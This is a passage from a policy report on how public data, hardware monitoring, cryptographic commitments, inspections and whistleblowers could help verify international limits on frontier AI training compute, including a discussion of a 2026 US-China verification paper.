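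| EU data centre register | Yes, though many operators failed to report | No: only Europe | Partly: no single member state can end it | No: yearly | No: figures for each site are confidential |
| Government AI institutes | No: most rely on voluntary access | No: China has no clear counterpart | Partly: one could close and the others continue | No: they mostly test finished models | Partly: they can compare results, but collect little on compute |

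Three of the sources have a full legal mandate, but in each case a government withholds the most useful figures. Outsiders can properly check only Epoch's database, and nobody is required to contribute to it. Combining the sources would help with both weaknesses but would not make any of them faster.

### The smallest useful change to each

To help verify a limit on building data centres, Epoch could buy a new high-resolution image of every listed site each quarter, and publish its counts of cooling units and fans separately from its estimates of chips. At an assumed $3,000 an image, 99 sites would cost about $1.2 million a year, which is less than 1 percent of the CTBTO's 2025 budget and which any large donor could pay. Operators would lose little secrecy, because satellite companies already sell such images. Epoch should not announce the dates in advance, because an operator who knew them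 could cover new equipment.

A second team based outside the United States, using images from a non-American supplier, would increase trust even more. China has little reason to accept counts from an American group that has worked for OpenAI.

To help verify an international agreement, the EU's compute notices would have to be shared outside the EU. The Commission could sign a confidentiality arrangement with one foreign regulator and pass on the developer's name, the estimated FLOP and the date the model crossed the threshold. The AI Act already allows such exchanges where necessary, so this would not require a new law. However, the foreign government would learn how much compute its rivals' companies devote to a model, and a leak would help competitors. It is also unclear who in Washington would receive the notices, since no federal regulator there collects anything similar.

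New York could act more easily than California because the new office that will run its law can write further rules. The office could require developers to state training compute, rounded to one significant figure, and the month in which training began. That would reveal roughly how large a company's newest model was without revealing how it worked. Other states might follow, as New York did when it adopted California's definition of a frontier model. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in carrying out its law to matter elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

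The OECD's incident framework would need only one more mandatory item, stating which model was involved and whether the developer had released it. An incident involving an unreleased model could then prompt other governments to ask whether the developer had declared the training run. The OECD's members could agree to this change, but China is not a member. Developers would also have to disclose models they might prefer to keep secret, and a developer violating the agreement would lie. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes the general point that self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight.

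China's filings lack a model version and a training compute figure. The country's internet regulator, the CAC, could add both to its form on its own authority. Publishing the compute figures would be risky while American officials are scrutinising China's chip supply, because a very large figure would suggest how many chips a company had.

A cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters computed from some data, would reduce this drawback. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) explains that the string does not reveal the data but lets the owner prove later that the data have not changed. The CAC could publish a string with each entry and disclose the figure itself only if a treaty required it. It would have to include a long random number in the calculation, because otherwise an outsider could try every possible figure. There are only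 about 360 figures with two significant digits between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP. The string would prove that nobody had altered the figure since publication, but not that the figure was correct.

Government AI institutes are the obvious hosts for a trial exchange like the one seismologists ran. Their international network started in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain and the EU but not China. IFP recommends that countries with such institutes work together to build technical capacity for verification, and that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

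It is harder to say who would take part for China. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, at least eight Chinese government and military bodies have a stake in AI policy, but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. If the institutes began with well-known commercial data centres, they would reveal almost no secret information in the trial. They would reveal far more if they went on to compare information about unreleased models.

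None of these changes would show where most chips are. Export controls might help, because the United States already has legal power over the chips its companies sell abroad. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that could start within about a year. Different checks establish whether chips are still where they should be, whether the buyer or user is legitimate, and whether anyone is using the chips for a prohibited purpose. The US export control agency, the exporters or accredited auditors could carry out the checks.

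Avellar and Grunewald think such checks could also help monitor a future AI agreement. But the checks would be a one-sided start. They do not cover Huawei's chips, which make up a large part of China's supply, and Beijing would probably see them as a way to enforce American sanctions.

### Two proposals for joining the sources

Krawec proposes an AI version of the IAEA's open-source database. The agency's software searches the web for keywords and labels each item with the country, facility, publisher and stage of the nuclear fuel cycle. An AI model predicts each item's relevance. Each analyst covers a set of countries and spends five minutes to an hour a day correcting the labels.

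The AI version would collect model announcements, research papers, company disclosures, patents, leaks and shipping records for computing hardware. Labels would cover the country, company, model and chip type. Krawec accepts that the database would always be incomplete.

A verifier could use such a database to bring together a Chinese model filing, a tender for cooling equipment and a satellite image of the same site. But the database could also make weak evidence look strong, because one press release can produce dozens of articles. It would be safer to label each claim with its original source, so that analysts could see when ten entries came from the same one. The IAEA keeps its database internal, while Krawec wants the AI version to be public. Researchers everywhere could then use it, but so could a government that wanted to find out which of its secrets had leaked.

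Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a more ambitious Global AI Monitoring Network, which would continuously monitor data on power grids, chip exports and cloud services and add measurements that companies volunteer. The network would belong to a new treaty organisation, modelled partly on the chemical weapons watchdog, which has long experience of working with industry. The organisation's inspectors would follow up anomalies, respond to requests from member states and routinely visit the largest sites.

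Existing sources could supply only fragments of the data that verification would require. Grid operators and cloud companies hold the most useful records, and nobody can make them share those records across borders. Inspections triggered automatically would also need a low rate of false alarms. If a monitoring network checked each of the estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts once a month, and wrongly flagged 5 percent of them each time, inspectors would make roughly 200 to 800 needless visits a year. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year, so the workload is conceivable. But every needless visit would put an innocent company's secrets at risk, and companies would soon press their governments to stop the visits.

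### The case for hardware, inspectors and insiders

Many specialists think better open data would not solve the main problem. Baker and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, treat satellite images and open sources as supplements to methods that rely on access to the chips or the people who run them. Harack and colleagues, writing for a governance institute at Oxford, say outside observation is of limited use for checking computations, because no state can reliably see in detail what a rival's chips are doing.

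Both groups would attach devices to the hardware. A network tap would intercept the data passing between chips and look for discrepancies with the work the operator had declared. Sensors would measure power use, and inspectors would then check whether the declared work added up to the total. Harack and colleagues describe how a complete system could protect the operator's secrets:

1. While the chips work, the hardware produces cryptographic commitments to the code, model and data.
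2. The other government receives these strings, which do not reveal the content.
3. Later, the operator sends the real data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and guard together.
4. Software there confirms that the data match the strings, tests them against the treaty's rules and releases only the result.

The commitments could come from security features already in some leading AI chips, or from new equipment that records all network traffic. Either way, inspectors would have to examine the hardware and then monitor it continuously.

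Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. Devices outside the chip might take only several months of focused work to design and install. New features inside the chip would take years, because manufacturers would have to redesign their products and then replace the old ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), part of a growing technical literature on the subject, lists tamper-proof enclosures and components that monitor a chip's memory traffic among the proposals.

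Whistleblower programmes could help sooner than technical methods. Baker and colleagues consider them relatively simple and ready to use, though their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The technical methods had received little attention by early 2025. Baker and colleagues cite $4.1 million in research grants for one family of devices in 2024, and a further $2 million to $10 million expected for hardware methods in 2025.

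This argument is strong for declared sites, because better satellite images would still not show what the chips were doing. But a tap can monitor only the chips it is attached to, and a secret data centre would have no taps. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that an agreement that cannot find hidden sites would monitor only the compute that states choose to show. Harack and colleagues likewise consider outside observation crucial for exposing incomplete declarations.

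Koopmanschap and Barten also explain that if a treaty successfully tracked new chips from the factory onwards, inspectors would only need to search for hidden chips made before the agreement began. A treaty could do this because very few companies can make advanced AI chips, the memory they need or the machines that print them. Records of where today's chips went would then be a baseline for that search. Because those records would be hard to recreate later, there is good reason to improve the datasets now, even if monitoring devices eventually do most of the routine work.

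### Three approaches in a joint US-China paper

On 24 November 2026, 12 Chinese, American and other researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what China and the United States could verify together. They ask how governments can turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. They discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and caution that the methods differ in maturity and need more research and testing.

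Suppose the claim is that nobody did a training run of 10^26 FLOP at a certain data centre in March. Under an oversight approach, an auditor or regulator might examine the operator's records and question its staff. A proof might consist of cryptographic commitments like those Harack and colleagues describe. Infrastructure could include the chips, power meters and buildings.

Oversight could make the most use of existing data, because European and Chinese regulators already collect documents about AI models and the AI institutes already test the models. Today's public data would contribute almost nothing to a proof of compliance, which needs records made while the chips were running the computation.

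Satellite datasets could help with infrastructure, mainly by ruling sites out. To complete that run within March, a site would need about 54,000 H100e, assuming it used 8-bit numbers and ran at 35 percent of peak speed. With Nvidia's GB200s, this would take roughly 45 megawatts of power. Inspectors could therefore skip a site with cooling for only 20 megawatts, unless they suspected it was contributing to a run spread over several sites. They would still need access to the larger sites, but they would have far fewer to visit.

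### Could public data make states more secretive?

Better datasets might encourage organisations to hide the information the datasets are meant to reveal. There is little direct evidence of this. The best example is the reported drop in Chinese openness that led Epoch to hide the names of Chinese clusters. But American export controls gave Chinese organisations a strong reason to say less anyway, so it is hard to know how much the attention from think tanks mattered.

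The risk that companies will hide evidence probably depends on the kind of evidence. A company can easily delete a tender notice or leave a chip type out of a technical paper, but hiding the cooling for 100 megawatts of computers means choosing a less efficient design or a more awkward site. Public data are therefore more likely to lead companies to withhold documents than to change their buildings, but researchers often need those documents to find the buildings.

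Epoch could handle this much as the seismologists handled their two levels of data. It could publish each site's location, power and date of observation, and share the documents that led to its discovery only with vetted researchers, including some in China. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest opening some monitoring methods to public testing and keeping others secret, so that a cheat would have to worry about both.

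A treaty could go further and forbid concealment, as several arms control agreements between two states have done. Until then, governments can make openness less risky by building AI data centres away from military equipment and other sensitive sites, as Harack and colleagues suggest. Outsiders could then photograph the cooling units, and inspectors could eventually visit, without seeing much that the state had a good reason to hide.
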